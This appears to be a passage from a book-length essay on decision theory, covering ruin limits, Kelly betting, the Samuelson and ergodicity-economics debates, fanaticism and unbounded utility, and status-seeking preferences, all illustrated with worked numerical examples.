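So he should choose the investment with the largest (m − d)/σ. Suppose that disaster means ending with 5 or less. An investment with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2 has a ratio of 3, so the chance of disaster is at most 1/9. One with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5 has a ratio of 2, so the chance is at most 1/4. He picks the first, although it pays less on average.

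If he knows all the probabilities, he can minimise the chance of disaster directly, and doing so maximises his expected utility. His utility is 1 for any outcome above d and 0 for any other, so his expected utility is the chance of avoiding disaster. This rule looks too crude, because he would give up a fortune to reduce the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001, and he wouldn't care whether he fell short of d by a penny or lost everything.

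It seems more sensible to cap the chance of ruin and pursue profit within that cap. Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, argues that such a cap can itself be a reason to maximise expected utility, and that any increasing function with an upper limit can serve as the utility curve over a suitable range. The simplest case is u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), where w is wealth. Suppose a trader has 100 and will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of ever losing it all. She chooses a so that e^(−100a) = 0.01, which makes a about 0.046, and takes a gamble only if it doesn't lower her expected utility.

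This keeps the average of e^(−aw) at or below its starting value of 0.01. Once her money is gone, e^(−aw) is at least 1, so a chance of ruin above 1 per cent would push the average above 0.01. She can therefore gamble as long as she likes without exceeding her limit. To risk 10 on an even chance, she must stand to win at least 19.1. She behaves like someone with a concave utility curve, although she chose the curve only to limit the danger of ruin. She didn't have to choose this curve, since she could also stay within the limit by never gambling.

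### Staking a share of one's wealth

Ruin does further harm in a series of bets, because someone who has lost everything can't place the next one. Suppose a gambler may bet as often as he likes on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Heads doubles his stake and tails loses it. If he stakes everything every round, his expected wealth grows by a factor of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 each time, so after ten rounds it is 6.2 times what he started with. But he goes bankrupt unless he wins all ten rounds. He has only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of doing that, which would leave him with 1,024 times his original wealth.

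The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar example. A start-up has a 20 per cent chance of paying an investor back tenfold, and otherwise she loses her investment. Someone who puts all her money into one such company after another is almost certain to be bankrupt after ten rounds. In the textbook's second case, an investor gets £100,000 every year, puts each sum into a different start-up and sets her winnings aside. One success in ten years brings £1 million, as much as she would have had by keeping all her money in the bank. Her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The start-ups are equally risky in both cases, but in the second, a loss does not stop her from investing again.

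In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake if he wants his wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose that he stakes a fraction f of his wealth each round. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses it has changed by a factor of

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

The logarithm of this factor, divided by the number of rounds, is his average growth rate. In a long series about 60 per cent of the rounds are wins, so the growth rate approaches

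g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

This is largest where its slope is zero:

0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2.

He should stake 20 per cent of whatever he has. In general, if he wins with probability p and a win brings a profit of b times the stake, the fraction he should stake is f = p − (1 − p)/b. For the start-ups, where b is 9, this is 11 per cent.

If the gambler stakes 20 per cent of his wealth each round, it grows by about 2 per cent a round in the long run. If he stakes 40 per cent, his expected wealth rises by 8 per cent a round, but his actual wealth almost certainly shrinks in the long run. A loss of 40 per cent followed by a gain of 40 per cent leaves him with only 84 per cent of his money, and he doesn't win often enough to make up for this.

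The function g(f) is also the expected gain in logarithmic utility from a single bet. Somebody with Bernoulli's utility curve would therefore stake 20 per cent even if he could bet only once.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but denied that a long series of bets gives everyone a reason to maximise growth. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, he complained that authorities kept being tempted to think that growth-maximising would also maximise, or nearly maximise, the expected utility of final wealth. It does so for someone with logarithmic utility, but people with other curves should choose other stakes. This is how four of them should bet on the 60 per cent coin, and what happens to each unit of money they start with:

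| Utility of wealth w | Share staked | Average after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/w | 10% | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| log w | 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| √w | 38% | about 1,650 | 1.1 |
| w | 100% | about 83 million | 0 |

These stakes don't depend on how many rounds remain. With square-root utility, for example, each round multiplies expected utility by 0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f), so a person maximizes her expected utility by choosing, in every round, the f that makes this factor largest.

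Fight Finance, a teaching site, retells one of Samuelson's examples, in which each dollar becomes $2.70 or $0.30 with equal chances. Suppose the alternative is to keep the dollar in cash. The gamble's growth factor is √(2.70 × 0.30) = 0.9, so a growth-maximiser keeps the cash. But the gamble multiplies expected square-root utility by 1.095 a round, so a person with that utility function should prefer staking everything every round to keeping it all in cash. After 100 rounds she has an 18 per cent chance of being ahead, and after 1,000 rounds about 0.1 per cent. She should still prefer the gamble, because her rare wins would give her such high utility.

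Few people would want to follow her, but this seems to be a reason to doubt that their utility for vast fortunes is a square root, and it doesn't refute Samuelson. Over a long series, the law of large numbers makes a gambler's growth rate more predictable but his final wealth less predictable. Samuelson had attacked a similar mistake about insurance in his 1963 essay *Risk and Uncertainty*. If a company insures twice as many ships, its average loss per ship becomes more certain, but the likely error in its forecast of the total loss rises by about 40 per cent.

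Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, points out that Kelly's rule maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach large, distant goals. He lists among its bad properties the extremely large stakes it requires on very favourable short-term bets. If a coin lands heads 95 per cent of the time, the rule requires a gambler betting on heads at even money to stake 90 per cent of his wealth, and one tail would leave him with a tenth of it.

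The logarithmic strategy can also take a long time to pull ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, finds that it may need very many plays in risky business ventures, but only a moderate number when risk is low. On the 60 per cent coin, somebody who stakes 20 per cent has about a 70 per cent chance of being ahead of somebody who stakes 10 per cent after 100 rounds, and about a 94 per cent chance after 1,000. The more cautious gambler gives up some growth in return for smaller swings in wealth, and that does not seem to be a mistake.

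### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters reverses Samuelson's objection. He thinks the growth of wealth explains people's caution, and that economists invented utility curves because they had left out time. He and his colleagues call their approach *ergodicity economics*. A quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible results equals its average over time for one person.

Wealth is often not ergodic, meaning that its average across many people differs from what one person can expect over time. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, give the example of a coin that raises a person's wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a toss. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time she loses about 5 per cent a toss.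 A few extremely lucky players keep the average up while nearly everyone else becomes poor.

In *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, Peters observes that the expected change in logarithmic utility, divided by the time a gamble takes, equals the expected growth rate of wealth. "No utility required, no psychology required", he writes. On his view, a person who wants her wealth to grow should maximise its expected logarithm if each bet multiplies it by some factor, but should maximise expected money if each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum.

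Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility never depended on averages over time, and they cite Ramsey's essay among the justifications that don't use them. This seems right, because when the official in Ramsey's construction is indifferent between a good post and a coin toss between high office and dismissal, she is judging a single toss that will never be repeated. Her expected utility is an average that describes her preference, whether or not anyone ever receives that average.

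Doctor and colleagues also give a case in which the expected growth rate is a bad guide to choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, so she is sure to end with less than a cent. The second multiplies it by ten each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. This gives her a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million, and otherwise leaves her with practically nothing. The first process has the higher expected growth rate, because the second's rare loss leaves so little wealth that its logarithm is a huge negative number. Yet almost everyone would choose the second.

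The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which ranks the processes the same way. An economist can respond by choosing another curve, but Peters cannot. If he said that three rounds are too few for growth to matter, he would need another rule for short series, which would conflict with Meder and colleagues' claim that the best behaviour does not depend on the timescale.

Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on a standard investment problem. An investor divides her money between shares and a safe asset. Let μ be the expected return on the shares, r the safe return, σ the volatility of the shares and γ her relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for −1/w. By a result that Robert Merton published in 1969, the best share of her wealth to put into shares is

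(μ − r)/(γσ²).

Maximising growth gives the same formula with γ = 1. If shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20 per cent, an investor who maximises growth puts everything into shares, while one with γ = 2 puts in half. Toda grants that Samuelson's criticism won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility. His own objection is that ergodicity economics makes too few predictions. He says it gives no solution to an ordinary problem in which a person earns, spends and saves over three periods of life. That is a real gap, but "pseudoscience" is too harsh, since Peters's theory makes a definite prediction about simple bets and his colleagues have tested it.

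### The Copenhagen experiments

When bets multiply wealth, a growth-maximiser and a person with logarithmic utility make the same choices, as Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, notes. The experimenters therefore compared bets that multiply wealth with bets that add to it. They described each person's choices with the curve

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η),

which becomes the logarithm when η = 1 and a straight line when η = 0. A growth-maximiser should have an η of 0 when bets add fixed sums and 1 when they multiply wealth.

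Meder and colleagues tested 18 people in a brain scanner on two days, giving each of them about $155 a day to gamble with. The participants first learned how each of nine images changed their wealth, by a fixed sum on one day and by a fixed factor on the other. They then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images, knowing that a coin toss would decide which image in the chosen pair counted. At the end of each day, the experimenters applied ten randomly chosen results to each participant's wealth.

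In the 2019 preprint, Meder and colleagues reported an η of about 0.15 when bets added fixed sums to wealth and 1.15 when bets multiplied it. The raw choices support the prediction only for the multiplying bets. On each day, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different options in 25 choices. Participants took the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time when bets multiplied their wealth and 49 per cent of the time when bets added fixed sums, although a growth-maximiser would have avoided it in the second case.

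Doctor and colleagues objected that the participants received only the final payout, so an economist would apply utility to that payout rather than to each choice. They added that the outcome of a series of multiplying bets is harder to foresee, and that people avoid risks they can't assess.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the experiment with 58 people and a plan registered in advance. The screen now showed each participant's wealth, every choice took effect immediately, and the payout was proportional to final wealth. The estimates of η were 0.10 for bets that added to or subtracted from wealth and 1.06 for bets that multiplied it, and all 58 people were more cautious with the multiplying bets. Participants who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other.

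This is strong evidence that people adjust their betting to the kind of bet. It is weaker evidence against expected utility, because Skjold and colleagues tested what they call a "specific interpretation" of it, in which a person applies one fixed curve to each choice. Suppose a player has logarithmic utility for her *final* wealth. She has 1,000 points and may toss a coin to gain 440.5 or lose 407, the largest sums in the experiment. If this were her last bet, she should refuse, since taking it is worth only as much to her as having 924 points for certain. But if she is confident of winning another 5,000 points later, she should accept, since the bet is then worth √(6,440.5 × 5,593) points, slightly more than the 6,000 she would end with if she refused.

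Later winnings make no such difference when bets multiply her wealth. A toss that multiplies it by 2.164 or 0.427 has a growth factor of 0.96, so she should refuse it whatever factors come later. The same utility curve can therefore produce nearly straight-line behaviour in one session and logarithmic behaviour in the other. This may not explain the whole result, because the experimenters kept wealth within limits. The curve would also have to apply to points in the game, since the logarithm of a participant's total wealth would be nearly straight over such small sums.

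An even simpler explanation may be that some participants merely ranked the nine images from worst to best and chose the pair with the better average rank. They may well have done this, since they had only 2.2 seconds to choose. In both experiments, neighbouring images differed by roughly equal sums in the adding session and by roughly equal percentages in the multiplying session, so a participant who chose by rank would look like a growth-maximiser in both sessions. An experiment with unevenly spaced images could test this explanation.

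Two other studies give more mixed support. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey let people bet repeatedly on a coin biased in their favour, for which Kelly's stake was 20 per cent of the player's money. Skjold and colleagues report that the average stake was about 15 per cent, but stakes varied widely between players and from one bet to the next. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents*, found that people under time pressure were more likely than others to choose the growth-maximising option when bets multiplied their wealth, but that time pressure made no difference when bets added fixed sums.

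### Where the dispute stands

The two sides still disagree about what the theory of utility is for. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as the old growth rule "with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that no general theory of choice can leave out psychology. Eleven researchers, including Peters, replied that Ford and Kay were mistaken about their theory. Ford and Kay (2024) maintained their criticism in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*.

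In May 2025 Peters and the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme, who worked on both Copenhagen experiments, published a post titled "Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility". According to DRCMR, the Danish research centre where Hulme works, they argue that people who follow the usual theories generally fail to maximise their utility over time. But utility in Ramsey's sense represents how a person ranks outcomes, not a stock she builds up over time. If she cares about how her life goes over time, the outcomes she ranks already include that. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), by other researchers, extends the growth approach to strategic games.

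Peters is right that a person who keeps reinvesting has good reason to avoid ruin even if she doesn't dislike risk, and economists who treat every gamble as a single event can miss this. This is the trader's second reason for caution, since she needs her capital for next year's contract. But her first reason has nothing to do with growth. If she plans to retire tomorrow and has one gamble left, she has no long run to consider, and her choice depends on how much she wants the money and how much she would mind the disgrace.

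## Can an outcome be infinitely bad or unlimitedly good?

The trader who valued staying in business at £5,000 would still risk her firm if the odds were good enough. Some people say they would never accept any chance of ruin, however much they stood to gain. If they mean it, they can't be maximising expected utility as we have described it, because no number is low enough to be their utility for ruin.

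Suppose that a woman prefers £20,000 to £10,000, and prefers either to ruin. Let £10,000 have utility 0, £20,000 utility 1 and ruin utility −L. A gamble that ruins her with probability q and otherwise leaves her with £20,000 has an expected utility of (1 − q) − qL. This is better than keeping £10,000 if

q < 1/(1 + L).

If L is 999,999, she should accept any chance of ruin below one in a million. A larger finite L lowers this limit but never to zero, so she would refuse every chance of ruin only if L were infinite.

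Her preferences break the *continuity* or *Archimedean* axiom, which is part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. It requires that if she prefers a first outcome to a second and the second to a third, she will give up the second for a chance at the first, as long as the risk of getting the third instead is small enough. Ramsey's eighth axiom also rules out her preferences, because no number of steps as large as the one from £10,000 to £20,000 would add up to the step from ruin to £10,000. His observer couldn't find a midpoint between ruin and £10,000 either. She thinks a coin toss between them is worse than any outcome without ruin but better than ruin, so no outcome is exactly as good as the toss.

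We can still describe her with two numbers for each option, the chance of ruin and the expected utility if she escapes it. She chooses the option with the lower chance of ruin, and considers the utilities only if the chances are exactly equal. Philosophers call this a *lexical* ordering because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

If someone treats ruin as infinitely bad, money can decide her choice only when her options carry exactly the same chance of ruin, and such ties are rare. Suppose one option has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin and otherwise pays £1 million, while another pays £1 and has a chance of ruin that is lower by one in a trillion. She must take the £1. Nearly everything she does changes her chance of ruin slightly, so her wish for money would hardly ever affect her choices. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities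 and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe the reverse case, "generalized infinity obsession", the view that any increase in the chance of an infinitely good outcome is worth giving up any finite good.

### Does anyone have such preferences?

In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis gives the example of walking to the shops when a car might kill you on the way. It would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper to avoid this risk. Someone who thinks death is infinitely bad could reply that staying at home is dangerous too, since people need food. A trip made only for pleasure is therefore a better test. Suppose a woman drives to dinner with a friend, knowing that the drive adds one in ten million to her chance of dying. If she maximises expected utility, dying can be at most ten million times as bad for her as missing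 the dinner.

The same goes for bankruptcy. Anyone who leaves a safe job to open a restaurant accepts a higher chance of bankruptcy in return for profit or independence. People may not think about such small risks, but probably few would cancel dinner if they heard the figure.

People make sacrifices to avoid small risks. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes Kayla, who has a cough that is very likely an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday party because the cough might be COVID-19 and she might infect her grandfather. Her choice makes sense if his death would be a very large but finite loss. If the chance of infecting him were one in a billion, she would probably go.

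Someone may also say that no amount of money would make her risk her life, and she may be right about large risks. Suppose that death has utility 0, her present life 1, and life with unlimited money 1.1. Then no sum could persuade her to accept a chance of death above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, but she would accept a one-in-a-million chance for a modest sum. She refuses the large risks because money can add only a limited amount to her utility, and she need not think death infinitely bad.

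Infinite dread can also make people reckless. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* considers a patient who will die within weeks unless she has surgery, which may give her a long and happy life or kill her at once. The paper explains her choice by giving the long life infinite utility. But she would then choose surgery even if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If she would refuse at those odds, a finite utility explains her choice better. A business owner with an infinite dread of bankruptcy would likewise take any gamble, however expensive, that even slightly improved a failing firm's chance of survival.

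### The logarithm near zero

Bernoulli's logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so losing everything is infinitely bad, but any smaller loss is only finitely bad. A person with this utility function and £10,000 would pay only about 14 pence to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of being left with a penny. She would give up half her fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss only if that loss would leave her with less than about £10^(−301,000).

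Logarithmic utility falls to minus infinity only at zero wealth, and even there it represents the dread of ruin badly. A one-in-a-million chance of having nothing and a one-in-two chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't be used to rank them, although anyone who dreads ruin would much prefer the first. But Bernoulli counted the ability to earn as wealth, so a bankrupt person who can still work has more than nothing, and the risk of bankruptcy lowers expected logarithmic utility by only a finite amount.

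### Menger's game

The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that Bernoulli's curve solves the St. Petersburg game only because the prizes grow too slowly to make the expected utility infinite. The prizes double in money, so their utilities, which Bernoulli measured by logarithms, rise by equal steps. Menger made the prizes grow so fast that their utilities double.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* works through such a game for someone whose utility for a prize is the base-10 logarithm of its dollar value. He tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $100 if the first toss is heads. Each further toss squares the prize.

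| Tosses | Chance | Prize | Utility | Chance × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $100 million | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $10¹⁶ | 16 | 1 |

The last column continues without end, so the expected utility is infinite. Similar games exist for every utility curve with no upper limit, since each toss can always be assigned a prize with at least twice the utility of the one before. Replacing money with utility therefore doesn't remove the paradox by itself.

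Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argued that mathematical errors invalidate Menger's conclusion. A player with logarithmic utility won't pay an unlimited price for the game, because he won't risk ending up with nothing. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) puts the limit at his wealth plus the smallest prize. If he has $1,000 and the smallest prize is $100, he would pay anything below $1,100, provided somebody lent him the difference. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger's proof needs no ticket price, because we can instead offer the player a choice between the game and a sure sum. This reply seems to settle the matter. The player should prefer the game to a sure trillion dollars, although he will win less than that seven times in eight.

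Nobody could pay 10¹⁶ dollars. If the prizes stop at $100 trillion, the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + 14/8 = 4.75, and the game is worth about $56,000 to a player who owns nothing else. That price is finite, though odd for a gamble that pays $100 half the time. But Ramsey's outcomes needn't be money, so limiting the money doesn't rule out infinite expected utility if the player can want other things without limit.

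Menger's game also breaks the continuity axiom. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing it has infinite expected utility, so it is better than any sure prize. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a half chance of playing has the same expected value as playing for certain, although it is plainly worse. The paper replaces the single infinity with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Half of an infinite number is then smaller than the whole, so the two options can be ranked, but continuity still fails.

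### Ramsey's finite minds

Ramsey's fifth axiom, on equal differences, implies that utility has no upper limit. If high office is better than a good post, there must be something better than high office by the same amount, something better than that by the same amount again, and so on.

Ramsey avoided Menger's game by considering only finitely many outcomes. He said he had "nothing useful to say" about infinite cases, except that he doubted the mind could contemplate more than a finite number of alternatives. He thought the mind had to lump an infinity of possible answers into a finite number of groups.

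Lumping outcomes together doesn't make the game any easier to value. If the player treats every run of more than twenty tosses as a single case, he must still average the utilities of all the prizes in it, and that average is infinite. Ramsey could refuse to rank such a gamble, which is reasonable in an account of human psychology but leaves the player without advice.

Even gambles with two outcomes cause problems if utility has no upper limit. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

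If your utility is proportional to years of life, each trade multiplies your expected utility by 9.99, so you should accept them all. Beckstead and Thomas call this *recklessness*. They call a theory *timid* if it sometimes allows you to refuse a tiny extra risk, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. If you think each trade is an improvement but don't prefer the last ticket to the first, your preferences aren't transitive, and Ramsey's third axiom fails.

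### Ignoring tiny chances

In 1714 Nicolas Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon later set the limit at one in 10,000, because a man of 56 doesn't worry about his chance of dying within the next day, which was about one in 10,189. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) reports an experiment supporting Nicolas's conjecture that people neglect such chances. But this can be unwise, because someone who ignored a one-in-10,000 risk of death every day for thirty years would have about a two-in-three chance of dying from it.

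Buffon's limit doesn't solve the problem in Menger's game either. It leaves the first thirteen rows of the table, which have a total expected utility of about 13, so the player should still find the game as good as a sure $10 trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that *every* outcome of a gamble may have a probability below the limit, as in a lottery with 20,000 tickets and a different prize for each. They consider a better rule, under which a person ignores only the very best and very worst results of each gamble, except to break ties. But under this rule, if the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the limit, it is no better than a chance just above the limit of creating one.

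### Accepting the long shots

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that we should prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a modest good for certain, because rejecting this conclusion has worse implications. If value has a ceiling, for example, the best choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, because the more good the world already contains, the less we can add.

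Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies. Their argument depends on the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant events to both. Russell shows that this principle leads to a contradiction if we allow St. Petersburg lotteries. Let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We then toss one extra coin. If it lands heads, lottery X creates one life and lottery Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y change places.

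X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W has the same probabilities, but each number of lives is one higher, so W is better than either. By the principle, W here and an exact copy of W in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, so the two pairs always create the same number. Russell concludes that the general principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, although a restricted version can still support it.

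Accepting that outcomes can be unlimitedly good has other unwelcome consequences. A player in Menger's game would be willing to exchange any prize he won for another play. If he also believes that an infinitely good outcome is possible, he must prefer any chance of it to any finite good, because he already prefers the same chance of some long but finite life, and an endless life would be better still. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, objects that he would then have to keep chasing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, since he can't be certain that it is impossible. Beckstead and Thomas add that his main reason not to smoke might be the hope of living until somebody discovers how to give him infinite value, and that avoiding lung cancer might matter little by comparison.

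### A ceiling on utility

Suppose instead that the utility of t more years of happy life is t/(t + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A person with this curve accepts the devil's first five trades, which give her a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth however many years he offers, because more years could raise her utility by at most 0.1 per cent and the extra risk would lower her expected utility by slightly more than that.

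A ceiling on utility can also require choices that seem less sensible than stopping there. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone whose utility is close enough to its ceiling at 10¹⁰ years must choose the first to avoid the extra second of misery.

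A ceiling on value is harder to defend in ethics than in Ramsey's theory. If each additional good life is worth as much as the last, a ceiling seems arbitrary. But Ramsey's utilities represent what a particular person wants, and she may hardly care whether she lives for 10¹⁰ years or 10⁸⁰. According to *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, Aumann argued for a ceiling on similar grounds. Without one, some prize would be so good that a person should trade a long and happy life for a gamble with a tiny chance of winning it and death otherwise.

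If utility had a ceiling, Ramsey could not keep his fifth axiom in its full form, but his method of measurement would still work. The observer could still find midpoints between any two outcomes, and would need equal steps only where they fit below the ceiling. Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's postulates, which cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require utility to have a floor as well as a ceiling. The floor rules out a logarithmic utility function, which falls without limit near zero.

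Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. This fits Ramsey's approach, in which the limits on a person's utility depend on what she wants. She can dread ruin enough to refuse nearly every gamble that might cause it, yet still accept the small risk of driving to dinner.

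## Can status or power be what an agent maximises?

Anyone can follow the expected-utility rule, whatever she wants. Ramsey's axioms require her preferences to fit together, so if she prefers office to a fortune and a fortune to poverty, she must also prefer office to poverty. They don't require her to want the fortune. (Whether a theory that allows any goal still rules anything out is a separate question.)

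### A candidate who cares only about office

Suppose a candidate has £10,000 in campaign funds and needs £20,000 to win an election. She cares only about holding office, so outcomes in which she holds it have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. Someone offers her a gamble that doubles her fund with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes all of it. Its expected value is 0.4 × £20,000 = £8,000, which is £2,000 less than she already has. But if she declines, she is sure to lose. The gamble raises her expected utility from 0 to 0.4, so she should take it.

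Suppose she wins both the gamble and the election. She still has her £20,000, but must give up office if the fund ever falls below that sum. A friend now offers her a bet with a 90 per cent chance of gaining £10,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing £10,000. On average she would gain £8,000. But the bet would lower her chance of staying in office from 1 to 0.9, so she should refuse it.

Her utilities are the same as before, though an observer who records only sums of money will think she has lost her nerve. Like that of Bernoulli's prisoner, her utility curve for money has a single step. She used to have too little money to reach the step, and now she has just enough.

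She was also right to stake everything at once. If she bet £1,000 at a time at even money, with a 40 per cent chance of winning each bet, she would have only a 1.7 per cent chance of reaching £20,000 before running out of money, because she would tend to lose money over many bets at those odds. If her chance of winning each bet were 60 per cent, she should make small bets, which would give her a 98.3 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent for a single large one. Lester Dubins and Savage worked out the general theory of such problems in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965).

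We can learn a person's goals from how she ranks outcomes she could have for certain, and her attitude to risk from how she ranks gambles among them. The candidate's outcomes have only two levels of utility, so her choices among gambles can't reflect an attitude to risk as well as her goal. Any expected-utility maximiser with that goal would choose whichever option gave the best chance of office. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the candidate loves risk when she is poor and hates it when she is in office.

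People with the same goals can judge gambles differently when some outcomes fall between the best and the worst. Ramsey's observer measured the utilities of two officials who ranked their four career prospects in the same order but judged coin tosses among them differently. Conversely, a miser and a philanthropist have different goals but will accept the same gambles if the miser has square-root utility for the money he keeps and the philanthropist has it for the money he gives away.

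### Status depends on what other people have

If someone cares only about her own wealth, we can describe an outcome by her bank balance. For someone who wants to be richer than her neighbours, the description must also include their wealth, because her rank can change while her balance stays the same.

Suppose a manager earns £50,000, her colleague earns £49,000, and she cares only about earning more than he does. Their employer offers to raise her pay by £1,000 and his by £3,000. She would rather neither of them got a raise, since the raises would leave her £1,000 behind him. The choice involves no risk, so only her goal can explain her preference.

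Now suppose that she can toss a coin to raise or lower her pay by £5,000. She should refuse, because tails would put her behind her colleague. But if his pay will rise or fall with hers by the same amount, she will stay ahead either way and has no reason to refuse. Her preferences are consistent, because the two gambles have different outcomes once his pay is included. An observer who looked only at her pay would think the gambles were the same and her preferences inconsistent.

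### Insurance and lottery tickets

In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman asked why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A concave utility curve explains the insurance, but someone whose curve is concave everywhere should never buy a ticket for the money alone. Friedman and Savage proposed a curve that is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle, and concave again at high wealth.

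Suppose a clerk has £20,000, which has utility 20 for him, and near this level each extra £1,000 adds half a unit. If he had only £10,000, his utility would be 10. If he had £100,000, he could live like the owners of the firm, and his utility would be 120.

He has a 10 per cent chance of losing £10,000 in a fire. The expected loss is £1,000, and insurance costs £1,200. If he insures, he has £18,800 for certain, with a utility of 19.4. If he doesn't, his expected utility is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19, so he should insure. He can also buy a £1,000 lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of paying £81,000. He would lose £190 on average, but his expected utility would be 0.99 × 19.5 + 0.01 × 120 = 20.5, compared with 20 if he keeps his money, so he should buy the ticket too.

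Friedman and Savage added the final concave stretch of the utility curve to explain why lotteries have several prizes. If the curve kept getting steeper, people would always prefer one larger prize with a proportionately smaller chance of winning it.

Friedman and Savage also suggested why the curve might have this shape. They imagined a society with two classes, as Ray and Robson (2012) recall in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking*. Marginal utility diminishes as people get richer within either class, but increases when a gain lifts someone from the lower class to the upper one. The clerk resembles the candidate, except that the clerk also has ordinary uses for money.

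People with differently shaped utility curves can gain by trading risks. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an essay on an internet forum, describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who are equally likely to end up with 10 gold pieces each or 40 each. Amicus is content with the middle district, while Vespasian longs for a house on the coastal street. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they end up with 10 each, and that Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they end up with 40 each.

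Suppose the amount is 5 pieces, Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold, and Vespasian's is the square of his own. The pact raises Amicus's expected utility from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025. Vespasian is in effect selling Amicus insurance, as a rich insurer did for Bernoulli's merchant, but he does it because he wants the risk.

The Friedman–Savage curve has had critics since Harry Markowitz attacked it in 1952. One complaint is that Friedman and Savage chose its shape to fit the behaviour they wanted to explain. Another is that the bends stay at fixed levels of wealth. If everyone in a country grew several times richer, most people would move past the first bend and, as Ray and Robson point out, would then want less insurance against large losses.

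Friedman noticed in 1953 that people on the convex stretch should keep gambling until they leave it. Someone with £60,000 and the clerk's utilities would accept an even chance of £20,000 or £100,000. The average utility of these two sums is 70, which on a convex curve is more than the utility of £60,000. If fair bets were easy to find, there would soon be few people left in the middle of the distribution.

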